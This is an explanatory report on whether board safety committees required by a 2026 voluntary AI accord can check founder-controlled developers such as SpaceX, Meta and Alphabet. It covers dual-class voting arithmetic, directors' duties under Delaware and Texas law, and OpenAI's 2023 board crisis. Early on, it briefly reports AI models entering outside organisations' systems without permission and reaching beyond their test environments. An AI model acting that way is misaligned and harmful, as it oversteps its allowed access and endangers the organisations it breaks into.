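# Can a board appointed by the company check a founder-controlled AI developer? Safety boards, independent directors and external audit

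## What is a board supposed to check, and how can a founder control it?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement on the safety of the most capable AI systems. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 together with executives of six companies: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Nearly the whole text appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company commits itself to four layers of controls and audits:

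1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned (whether it behaves as its developers intend), both in training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
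4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the other layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The words about hacking followed recent incidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

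Nobody can enforce the Accord in court and, as Mascellino noted, it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

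Two months later, on 3 December 2026, the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House then announced a short timetable. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, had replaced xAI in the group since September. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is the weakest, since each company only "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the January date, in the White House wording that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

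The other layers depend on the board committee, because the internal team and the auditor both report to it. If they find something alarming and the chief executive wants to go ahead anyway, the disagreement goes to the committee. At some of the signatories, including Zuckerberg's Meta and Musk's SpaceX, the chief executive is also the founder and holds enough votes to choose the directors. Zuckerberg also helped shape the Accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to his thinking around a state dinner the week before, and Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cited reports that he pitched it at the dinner and then wrote the draft. A founder can want a real check on founders, but the wording of the fourth layer, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding'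 Frontier AI Safety* (2026), leaves open who picks the committee, whom its members must be independent of, and whether it may stop anything.

### Shares, votes and directors

A share is a claim on part of a company's profits and normally carries one vote. Shareholders vote on a few matters, chiefly the election of directors, mergers, and changes to the charter, the company's founding document. The board of directors is responsible for almost everything else. It hires the chief executive, sets their pay, can dismiss them at any time, and approves the company's largest decisions. Most directors serve part-time, meet a handful of times a year, and depend on management for much of what they know.

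Shareholders are supposed to choose the directors, the directors supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company. Under founder control, the chief executive also holds most of the shareholder votes, and so decides who sits on the board that is meant to supervise them.

The rules for electing directors of large US companies mostly come from the law of Delaware, where many public corporations are incorporated (SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, whose rules differ). Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and the existing board usually nominates one candidate for each seat. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win, though many large companies require each director to win a majority. Under either rule, a founder with 51% of the votes fills every seat on a nine-member board, unless the charter provides for another method.

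Shareholders with a majority of the votes can also ordinarily remove a Delaware director without giving a reason. The main exception is a staggered board, where only some of the seats come up for election each year and shareholders generally need a cause, such as misconduct, to remove a director. If the charter permits it, a majority holder can act without a meeting by signing a written consent.

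The other shareholders can sell their shares, sue (discussed below), or put forward a proposal for the annual meeting. Most such proposals are precatory, meaning that the board may ignore them even if they pass, and a controlling founder can defeat them alone. Rule changes may also limit these proposals. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in September 2026 to rescind the federal rule behind them, and the Corporation Law Council's *White Paper on Stockholder Proposals* (2026) offers a draft Delaware replacement. Under the draft, a corporation worth $100 billion or more would face at most three precatory proposals a year, with preference for those whose backers own the most stock. An investor worried about AI safety would have to compete with other shareholders for one of those three places.

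### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit and not their own. Its two main parts are the duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and the duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders without being swayed by private interests. If directors meet both duties, courts will rarely second-guess their decisions, even those that turn out very badly. Shareholders have much lighter obligations when they vote and may mostly follow their own interests. This is one reason a founder has much more freedom when voting as a shareholder than when making decisions as chief executive.

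The part of the duty most relevant to AI safety is oversight, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 Delaware case about a health-care company. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to create a system that reports the company's central risks to them, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. Plaintiffs find this hard to show, but they sometimes succeed. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because, according to the complaint, the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety.

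Attorneys at Akerman, writing in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, found no final Delaware decision applying Caremark to a failure of AI governance, although they thought the older cases gave boards a blueprint. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board’s idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, argued that deference to a founder could itself be grounds for a suit. If the directors of Nvidia, one of the Accord's signatories, never questioned Huang, that failure is the Caremark problem in Tian's view. Huang does not hold a majority of Nvidia's votes, but a board can defer to a founder even when it has the power to dismiss him.

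The Accord's committee might make this duty slightly easier to enforce. Once auditors report to a committee in writing, its members can no longer claim that nobody told them, and a director who ignores a clear warning is in a worse legal position than one who never received it. The effect may be small, because courts have mostly applied Caremark to breaches of law and have been reluctant to extend it to lawful business risks, which may include releasing a dangerous model. Suits also come after the harm and are usually about money.

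In an ordinary company, directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, and the public benefits only where its interests coincide with theirs. A public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose stated in its charter, partly changes this. In Delaware, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI both use this form.

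The public benefit corporation form gives real legal protection to a director who wants to delay a profitable release, because lost revenue is no longer a nearly decisive argument against delay. But it protects the opposite vote almost as well. A director who balances the same interests and decides to release the model has also met the duty, provided the decision was informed, free of personal interest and not one that no sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A member of the public harmed by the model cannot bring that claim. The form also doesn't change how directors are elected, so whoever held the votes before still holds them.

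### The arithmetic of dual-class shares

If every share carries one vote, a founder has to own a little over half of a company to control it. Dual-class shares make the required stake much smaller, usually by giving the founder's shares ten votes each and the shares sold to the public one.

Let *f* be the fraction of all shares that the founder owns, and assume that nobody else holds the ten-vote kind. The founder then has 10*f* votes for every 1 − *f* votes in other hands. The total is 10*f* + (1 − *f*), or 9*f* + 1, so that

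founder's share of the votes = 10*f* / (9*f* + 1).

Setting this equal to one half gives 20*f* = 9*f* + 1, and so *f* = 1/11, or about 9.1%. For example, in a company with 1,100 shares, a founder with 100 of them casts 1,000 votes, and the owners of the other 1,000 shares also cast 1,000. One more share would give the founder a majority of the votes.

| Founder's fraction of all shares | Founder's share of the votes |
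|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 34.5% |
| 9.1% (one eleventh) | 50% |
| 16.7% (one sixth) | 66.7% |
| 20% | 71.4% |
| 30% | 81.1% |

In practice the threshold can be lower still, because some small shareholders never vote. If the owners of a fifth of the ordinary shares don't vote, the founder needs only about 7.4% of the company to hold half the votes cast. If other insiders also hold ten-vote shares, the founder needs a larger stake or their agreement.

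The formula also shows how much stock a founder can sell without losing control. Ten-vote shares usually turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells them. A founder who starts with 20% of the company can therefore sell more than half of that stake and still hold half the votes. Selling more would take the founder below half, unless the company changes its share structure. Meta investors sued to block a change of this kind, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. They say it would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars in shares without giving up control.

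When a founder's share of the votes exceeds their share of the stock, their influence over a decision exceeds their share of any loss it causes. A founder who owns one-eleventh of the company bears about nine cents of each dollar of value lost to a bad decision, and other shareholders bear the remaining ninety-one. These figures exclude harm to people outside the company.

Defenders of dual-class shares see the same gap as a protection, because a founder whom investors cannot dismiss can turn down short-term profit. In AI, that could mean holding back a model while rivals release theirs. The worry about investors has some basis. Basu reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the founder's votes would protect a reckless founder equally well, and they would still protect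 a cautious founder whose views changed.

### When the board says no

Suppose the directors of a founder-controlled company vote to hold back a model that the founder, as chief executive, wants to release. The chief executive has to follow their decision. But as a shareholder, the founder can remove the directors who voted against the release, by written consent or at a meeting, and elect a new board that reverses the decision. This could take days if the rules allow written consent and the board is not staggered.

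Directors have occasionally tried to reduce a controlling shareholder's power before it could be used against them. The Redstone family's holding company had about 80% of the votes at the American broadcaster CBS while owning about 10% of its stock. In 2018, during a dispute over a merger, the CBS board voted to issue new voting shares that would have left the family with a minority of the votes. The holding company had already rewritten the bylaws to require a 90% majority of directors for such a step, and a Delaware judge declined to restrain the holding company while the board acted. Although the board had expensive lawyers, a plain conflict of interest to point to and a willingness to fight, the two sides settled before any court decided whether the share issue was lawful.

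Most founders will never need to go that far, because directors know before they vote that they owe their seats to the founder's votes. US stock exchanges also exempt a controlled company, in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, from the rule that a majority of the board must be independent. Under those rules, an independent director is one who is not an employee and has no material business tie to the company. A director can meet that definition and still owe the seat entirely to the founder's votes.

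### Two meanings of "a company-appointed board"

So far "the board" has meant the board of directors, which gets its powers from the law. Companies also set up other bodies, often called "boards" or "councils", to advise on ethics or review risky products. The company decides what such a body may see, what it may decide and how long it lasts. Its members need not be directors, and those who are not have neither a director's duties nor a vote on whether to keep the chief executive.

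Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known body of this sort. It rules on what users may post but has no say over who runs Meta. It joined the debate about AI two days after the Accord with an open letter to developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

The committee in the Accord's fourth layer does the work of a safety board, meaning any committee or council that a company sets up to review the risks of its AI systems. Its members, however, are directors, with directors' duties and a claim to see the company's information. The committee's powers depend on what the full board delegates to it, and the full board can usually change its instructions or membership by a vote. The colleagues who appointed three firmly independent members to the committee may therefore outvote them.

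### Five tests for an overseer

Whether the overseer is a board of directors, a safety board, a trust or an auditor, the same five questions apply to it:

1. Does it learn of the problem in time?
2. Is it free of the founder in its appointment and its pay?
3. May it order a stop?
4. Will people obey the order?
5. Does it survive having given it?

"In time" means before the decision becomes hard to reverse. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. Warnings can also fail to reach the board. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord's reporting lines could help if the internal team and the auditor can reach the committee without going through the chief executive.

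Appointment and pay both give a founder influence over directors because either can end. A director who wants another term, or whose fees and share awards depend on the founder's goodwill, has a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to find the risk acceptable.

A board of directors has the legal authority to order a stop, but a committee or advisory council has it only if the governing documents grant it. A duty to "ensure" that the company fixes problems is a poor substitute, because the chief executive can say the fix is under way and release the model in the meantime.

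A board depends on staff to carry out its orders. If it orders a halt to a training run, an engineer with the right access has to stop the run, and that engineer may trust the founder more than a committee of part-time directors. Staff need to know beforehand whose instructions to follow if the board and the founder disagree.

If the founder's dual-class shares carry enough votes to replace the overseers within the week, their order only amounts to a delay. A delay can still be useful, because it forces the founder to override a warning openly and gives a regulator, a court or the company's own staff some time to react, provided that one of them knows about the warning and has some power to act.

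An overseer has to meet all five conditions. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met, all five would be met only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Under founder control, the conditions are not independent, because the founder controls both appointments and removals through the same block of votes, and employees who can see that are likely to follow the founder's orders over the overseer's.

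## How much power do the founders of leading AI developers hold over their boards?

Founders hold more than half the votes at three of the companies in the Accord: Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent) and SpaceX, which took over Musk's xAI in February 2026. At Anthropic, an outside trust can appoint most of the directors, whatever votes the founders hold. Most of the figures below come from the companies' own filings: SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus dated nine days before the shares began trading; Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026); and Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Occhino's *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* (2026) put Musk's stake in SpaceX at about 45%.

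| | SpaceX | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders with control | Elon Musk | Mark Zuckerberg | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Share of the stock | about 45% | about 13.5% | about 6% together |
| Share of the votes | 82.4% | just over 61% | 52.7% together |
| Offices | Chief executive, chief technical officer, chairman | Chief executive, chairman | Directors; neither is chief executive or chairman |
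| Who can remove directors | Ten-vote shareholders for five of the eight seats, all shareholders for three | A majority of all votes | A majority of all votes |
| Controlled-company exemption | Uses part of it | Qualifies, but keeps a mostly independent board | Has a mostly independent board |

### SpaceX

SpaceX has Class A shares with one vote each, which the public can buy, and Class B shares with ten. Musk holds about 92% of Class B. The Class B holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. All shareholders vote together on the other three seats, and Musk fills those too because he has 82.4% of the combined vote.

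The Class B holders keep their five seats as long as a single Class B share exists. In a letter to the company, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected to how long this right lasts and to its coming on top of the ten votes per share.

Only holders of a majority of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as director, chairman or chief executive, a protection Zuckerberg lacks. In most dual-class companies, the board has the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, even if the founder could retaliate, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX's directors could vote to hold back an AI model, but they could not fire Musk if he released it anyway.

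A fifth of the votes at SpaceX come from shares that Musk has not yet earned. In early 2026 the board granted him 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, and he can already vote all of them. He earns a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market-value targets and founds a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market-value targets and data centres in space. Other people hold only about 477 million Class B shares. Once the restrictions on sales after the listing end, Musk could therefore sell every share he has earned and still elect five of the eight directors, as long as he kept his job and the awards stayed in place.

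When it listed, SpaceX planned two board committees. The audit committee deals with the accounts and legal compliance, and the other deals with pay and nominations. Neither has AI safety in its stated remit, so to meet the Accord's fourth layer, SpaceX has to set up a new committee or add AI safety to the remit of an existing one.

### Meta

Zuckerberg has more than 61% of Meta's votes, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network. By the formula in the previous section, 61% of the votes corresponds to about 13.5% of the shares.

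As a controlled company, Meta is not required to have a mostly independent board, but it has one. Eleven of its twelve nominees in 2026 meet the stock exchange's test for independence, and the board can nominate only candidates recommended by a committee of independent directors. Zuckerberg could still nominate his own candidates as a shareholder and vote them in.

Two of Meta's board committees deal with AI risk. The audit and privacy committee oversees product compliance, including for generative AI. The risk and strategy committee advises on balancing growth against risk. It was formed in June 2025 and met twice that year.

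Under Meta's charter, every director stands for election each year as long as the ten-vote shares carry a majority of the votes. If they ever fall below a majority, the board automatically becomes staggered, with three-year terms, and only the board may fill vacancies. Directors therefore get secure seats only once Zuckerberg has lost control, and the security protects them from the public shareholders. The first directors with this protection would have been elected with his votes.

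At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders voted on proposals to end the dual-class structure and to publish voting results separately for each class of share. The board opposed both. According to the attendance figures in Meta's report of the meeting, the ten-vote shares made up about two-thirds of the votes present, so either proposal would have failed even if every ordinary share had backed it.

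### Alphabet

Page has 27.4% of the votes at Alphabet and Brin has 25.3%. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, another shareholder proposal, puts their combined stake at less than 11% of the company. Counting the non-voting Class C stock, they own about 6% of all shares. Alphabet can use Class C shares to pay staff and buy other companies without diluting the founders' votes.

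Founder control is weaker at Alphabet than at SpaceX or Meta, because neither founder has a majority of the votes alone. If Page and Brin disagreed about a dangerous model, the other shareholders would hold the deciding votes. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has less than 1% of the votes, so the board can dismiss him as an ordinary company's board could, provided the founders don't object. The chairman, John Hennessy, is an independent director. Page, Brin and Pichai make up an executive committee that could act on high-level business matters, but it did not meet in 2025.

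In October 2025 Alphabet set up a risk and compliance committee with access to all the company's records and staff. It met once that year. Its three members also make up the audit committee, which met thirteen times.

Alphabet's two founders can decide shareholder votes when they agree. In June 2026, all ten shareholder proposals at the company failed. One proposal, to give every share an equal vote, received about 31% of the vote, and the founders' votes were enough to defeat it.

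### The founder's levers

In the earlier example, the directors voted to hold back a model that the founder wanted to release. The founder can respond in several ways, some within hours and others over years.

The quickest way for a founder to control a board is to replace its directors. At SpaceX, Musk holds a majority of the Class B shares, so he can remove the five Class B directors by signing a written consent, without giving a reason. His share of the total vote lets him remove the other three in the same way. He can then fill the empty seats by written consent, without a meeting or notice to the other shareholders. He can also call a meeting himself, and the advance notice rules that bind other shareholders do not apply to him. Zuckerberg can also remove Meta's directors with or without cause, as can Page and Brin at Alphabet if they act together.

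If a Class B director resigns in protest, only the Class B holders or the remaining Class B directors can name a successor. The resignation may attract attention outside the company, but it also gives the founder a vacancy to fill.

Changing the charter takes longer. In Delaware, the board must first propose the amendment, and then holders of a majority of the votes must approve it. A founder therefore needs the board's cooperation, but one who elects the board can usually get it. Texas law by default requires two-thirds of the votes, which Musk has. More importantly, he can block changes. Any amendment that weakens the Class B shares needs a separate vote of those shares, and SpaceX may issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. The CBS directors' tactic of diluting the controlling shareholder would be much harder at SpaceX. The board could still create preferred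 shares with votes, but Class B holders choose five of its eight members.

The founder also has a lot of influence over which state's law applies to the company. A company can move its legal home if the board proposes the move and the shareholders approve it. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024 (Fortune, 2026). In February 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court made such moves easier in a case about the travel company TripAdvisor, whose controlling shareholder wanted to move it to Nevada. Minority shareholders argued that he wanted weaker liability rules. The court held that judges should defer to the board's decision because no lawsuit was pending or threatened and the benefit to the controller was speculative.

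Finally, the company can limit lawsuits. Shareholders who think directors have harmed the company normally bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Since 2025, Texas has allowed listed companies to require a minimum holding of up to 3% of the shares to bring such a suit, and SpaceX chose the full 3%, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach the threshold, but few could reach it alone. In the prospectus's table of directors, senior officers and holders of more than 5% of a class of shares, only Musk and Antonio Gracias hold more than 3%. Gracias, whose investment funds own nearly 4%, is one of the directors a suit would be likely to name.

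SpaceX's bylaws also rule out juries and class actions, and they send disputes to a Texas business court or, failing that, mostly to arbitration. A federal court has upheld a 3% threshold at another Texas company, but several of the other provisions are untested, and SpaceX warned investors that courts may strike some down.

Even a symbolic protest is hard for SpaceX's shareholders to arrange. To put an ordinary proposal to a vote, a shareholder must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so even a proposal that criticises Musk requires soliciting his vote. In May 2026 the California pension fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State called this the "most management-favorable governance structure" brought to US markets at such a scale, Occhino reported.

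### What a controlled board still owes

Founder control does not remove directors' legal duties. A director elected entirely by Musk's votes has the same duties as one elected by thousands of small investors, and so does a founder who is also a director or officer.

The directors' duty closest to AI safety is the duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty. It is narrow because most companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so plaintiffs have to prove bad faith. Plaintiffs usually must first show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue, because the right to sue belongs to the company.

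Boeing is a useful precedent because the case involved a dangerous technology. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge let a Caremark suit go ahead because the complaint alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

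Founder-controlled boards can also face such suits. Meta shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other directors over the company's privacy failures, arguing that they had let Meta break an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The case went to trial in July 2025, and the defendants settled on the second day, later agreeing to a $190 million payment to Meta. This is probably the best evidence that the duty has some force against a founder. But the failures were about a decade old by then, and Zuckerberg kept his positions and his voting power.

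The law is stricter when controlling shareholders do business with their own company, for example by selling it another firm they own. Delaware courts traditionally asked whether the deal was entirely fair, in both price and process, and put the burden of proof on the controller. Controllers could avoid this test only if they accepted, from the start, both a committee of independent directors with the power to refuse the deal and a vote of the other shareholders.

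In March 2025, with several companies leaving or threatening to leave the state, Delaware's legislature relaxed these rules in a law known as SB 21:

- For most deals either safeguard is now enough. A controller still needs both in order to buy out the other shareholders.
- Someone with less than half the votes counts as a controller only with at least a third of them and with managerial power over the company.
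- Courts presume that directors of a listed company are independent if they meet the stock-exchange test. The fact that the controller nominated or elected them does not by itself count against them.
- Controllers no longer owe damages for carelessness in that role.
- Shareholders who want to inspect records before suing usually get only formal ones, such as minutes and papers that went to the board.

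Shareholders often need internal records to show that a board ignored a risk, so the last change also makes Caremark suits harder. The Accord could partly make up for this, because an auditor's report to a board committee is a formal board paper that shareholders of a Delaware company could ask for. They normally couldn't get an engineer's worried email to a manager.

Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, went further in 2025 to protect directors. Its law presumes that directors and officers of a listed company act in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interest and within the law. Plaintiffs must rebut at least one of these presumptions and then prove a breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. A board that barely discussed the dangers of a new model might have failed Delaware's test, but under the Texas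 test its members would probably escape liability unless someone could prove that they did it on purpose. SpaceX can also ask a court to confirm at the start of a deal that a committee's members are independent, after which challengers need new facts to dispute that finding.

### Musk's pay at Tesla

The most famous recent attempt to enforce these duties against a founder concerned Musk's pay at Tesla, the carmaker he runs. In 2018 Tesla's board offered him stock options worth up to about $56 billion if the company met ambitious targets. About 73% of the votes cast by other shareholders supported the plan. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued in Delaware.

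Musk had only about 22% of Tesla's votes, so Tornetta had to show that Musk still controlled the decision. In January 2024 the judge, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, found that he did. She pointed to his stake, his standing as an exceptionally powerful chief executive, and his close ties to the directors who were supposed to bargain with him. Tesla then had to prove the plan was fair, and it failed. The shareholders' vote did not help Tesla, because the company had told them these directors were independent and had left out how the negotiations really went. McCormick cancelled the options.

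After the ruling, Tesla asked its shareholders to approve the same pay again, which they did in June 2024. It also moved to Texas. McCormick refused in December 2024 to let the second vote undo her judgment. In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed her on the remedy and restored Musk's options, which were by then worth well over $100 billion. The justices reasoned that cancelling them was unfair because Musk had already done six years of work that nobody could return to him. They awarded Tesla one dollar in damages and did not resolve whether he and the directors had broken their duties.

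A shareholder with only nine shares got a full trial and a finding that friendly directors had failed to bargain with a powerful founder, but the case ultimately cost Musk almost nothing. A similar case would be much harder to bring now. With 22% of the votes, Musk would fall below SB 21's one-third threshold and would not count as a controller in Delaware. In Texas, a holder of nine shares could not sue at all over a company with SpaceX's bylaws.

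Ira Ehrenpreis and Antonio Gracias were among the directors on the Tesla committee that handled the 2018 plan. When SpaceX listed, it named both to its own three-member committee on pay and nominations, with Ehrenpreis as chair.

### Why the rules protect money better than safety

In October 2026 Musk told investors that Tesla and SpaceX were exploring a merger. Occhino reported that he had stepped out of the talks as a "conflicted party" and that independent directors on each side had formed special committees to negotiate. Whether or not these committees are tough enough, everyone involved knew that Musk could not set the price for both companies.

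In a merger between two of Musk's companies, his interests openly conflict with those of other shareholders, and courts have spent decades working out how to police such conflicts. Corporate law has no such procedure for the release of a dangerous model. All the company's shareholders gain or lose together from a release, so judges treat it as an ordinary business decision and leave it to the board, even if the people most at risk own no shares.

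Shareholder suits also come only after the harm is done. This works tolerably for an overpriced acquisition, because a court can make the controller pay the difference, but compensation could not undo the harm from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

Shareholders have a stronger basis for challenging a board when a legislature turns a safety measure into law. In both Delaware and Texas, directors may take lawful risks but may not knowingly let the company break the law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on large AI developers, and a board can be faulted for failing to oversee compliance with them. SpaceX listed both acts among its regulatory risks. A voluntary promise such as the Accord gives shareholders a much weaker basis for a challenge.

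### The case for founder control

Meta's board defends the dual-class structure by saying it lets directors and management focus on the long term. Meta's history gives this some support. In 2022 its shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value, partly because investors disliked Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality. Many chief executives would have lost their jobs. Zuckerberg cut costs but kept the project going, and the shares later recovered. It is still debatable whether the project was a patient investment or an expensive mistake, but he was free to continue it.

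Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani developed the idea more carefully in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that a founder may see value in a plan that outsiders cannot yet judge. If investors could dismiss the founder at the first disappointment, they might end good plans along with bad ones, and some founders would never sell shares to the public. Investors who buy anyway know that the founder has control and can pay less for the shares.

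The same security might let a founder hold back a risky model while rivals release theirs. Founder control also makes responsibility clear. If Meta releases something reckless, the founder is responsible rather than a faction of the board, and a government that wants a company to stop can deal with one person who has the power to agree.

Zuckerberg argued in September 2026 that competition and liability give each company enough reason to build safely. On this view, customers will leave a developer whose models harm them, and courts will make it pay damages. If he is right, a founder's large stake in the company is a safeguard and the board matters less. The Accord, which he helped draft and which nobody can enforce in court, fits that view.

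The argument works for harms that a company can afford. It breaks down for the largest ones, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Let *G* be the company's expected gain from a release, *p* the chance of a disaster, *H* the harm it would do and *V* the value of the company, with *H* greater than *V*. The company comes out ahead whenever

*G* > *pV*,

although the expected harm is *pH*. Take a company worth $2 trillion, roughly SpaceX's value on its first day of trading, and a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the world $20 trillion. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $20 billion. A release that earns it $50 billion is a good bet for its owners and a terrible one for everybody else. This also assumes that victims can prove who harmed them and that courts award the full amount.

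The founder's percentage makes no difference to this calculation, because a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the company receives *s* of the gain and bears *s* of the loss. It does matter once the founder gets something that other shareholders don't, such as fame, political influence or the satisfaction of winning the race. Call this private benefit *B*. The founder then wants to release the model if

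*s*(*G* − *pV*) + *B* > 0, which is the same as *G* + *B*/*s* > *pV*.

The smaller a founder's stake, the more a private benefit matters to the founder relative to a gain for the company. For a founder with a 13.5% stake, a dollar of private benefit is worth as much as a $7.40 gain to the company as a whole. The founder's own safety also counts against a release, and could outweigh both gains if the founder believes the danger is real.

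### What happens as founders and companies age

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known case against permanent founder control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accepted that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it first sells shares, but objected to making the arrangement permanent. Technology and markets change, so a founder who was the right leader at 30 may no longer be at 60. Founders also tend to sell shares, so they bear less and less of the cost of their mistakes. They have little reason to give up control when it starts to do damage, because they would lose all its private benefits and receive only a small part of the increase in the company's value.

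Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed a sunset clause, under which the extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders without ties to the founder vote to extend them. SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet have no such clause. Musk can also pass ten-vote shares to family members and certain trusts without losing the extra votes, so control of a major AI developer could go to people investors never chose to back.

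Studies of share prices broadly support the worry about age. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that dual-class companies were at first worth more than similar companies with one class of share, but that the advantage tended to disappear within about six to nine years. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019), by Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely, found that older dual-class companies also fell behind in profit margins, innovation and productivity. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that, among companies listed for seven years or more, those with permanent dual-class shares traded at a substantial discount to those with sunset clauses.

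These are averages, and founders who agree to a sunset clause may differ in other ways from those who refuse. Meta has been listed since 2012 and Google since 2004, and both have earned their shareholders large returns. An investor who sold either stock seven years after listing because of this research would have missed later gains.

The studies also measure how founder control affects investors, not how it affects everyone else. If a sunset clause gave every Meta share one vote, the company could still lose no more than *V*, and the new majority might want the model released even sooner. The best reason to expect more caution from these shareholders is that many large funds own shares in almost every listed company. A disaster that cost the economy $20 trillion would hurt such a fund through its other holdings, so it has a financial reason to care about *H* that a founder with most of their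 wealth in one company lacks. Fund managers have seldom pressed companies hard on risks to the wider economy, and at founder-controlled companies they would lose the vote if they tried.

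## What does OpenAI's experience show about a board's power to stop a chief executive?

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Five days later he had the job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. Altman held one of six board seats and had no controlling votes, because OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders. He could not remove directors on his own, the way Musk can at SpaceX, so the case shows that a board's power can be limited even without founder control.

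OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in 2015 with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board governed both organizations, and its independent directors owned no part of the business. Microsoft, the largest investor, had put in billions of dollars but had no vote in choosing the directors.

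### Five days in November 2023

Besides Altman, the board consisted of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted Altman out. If Sutskever had sided with Altman and Brockman, the vote would have been tied.

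In their announcement on Friday 17 November (OpenAI, 2023), the directors said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chairman but kept him as president. Brockman resigned that day. By his account, Murati was the only senior manager who had known in advance. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) includes his account and describes the following days in detail.

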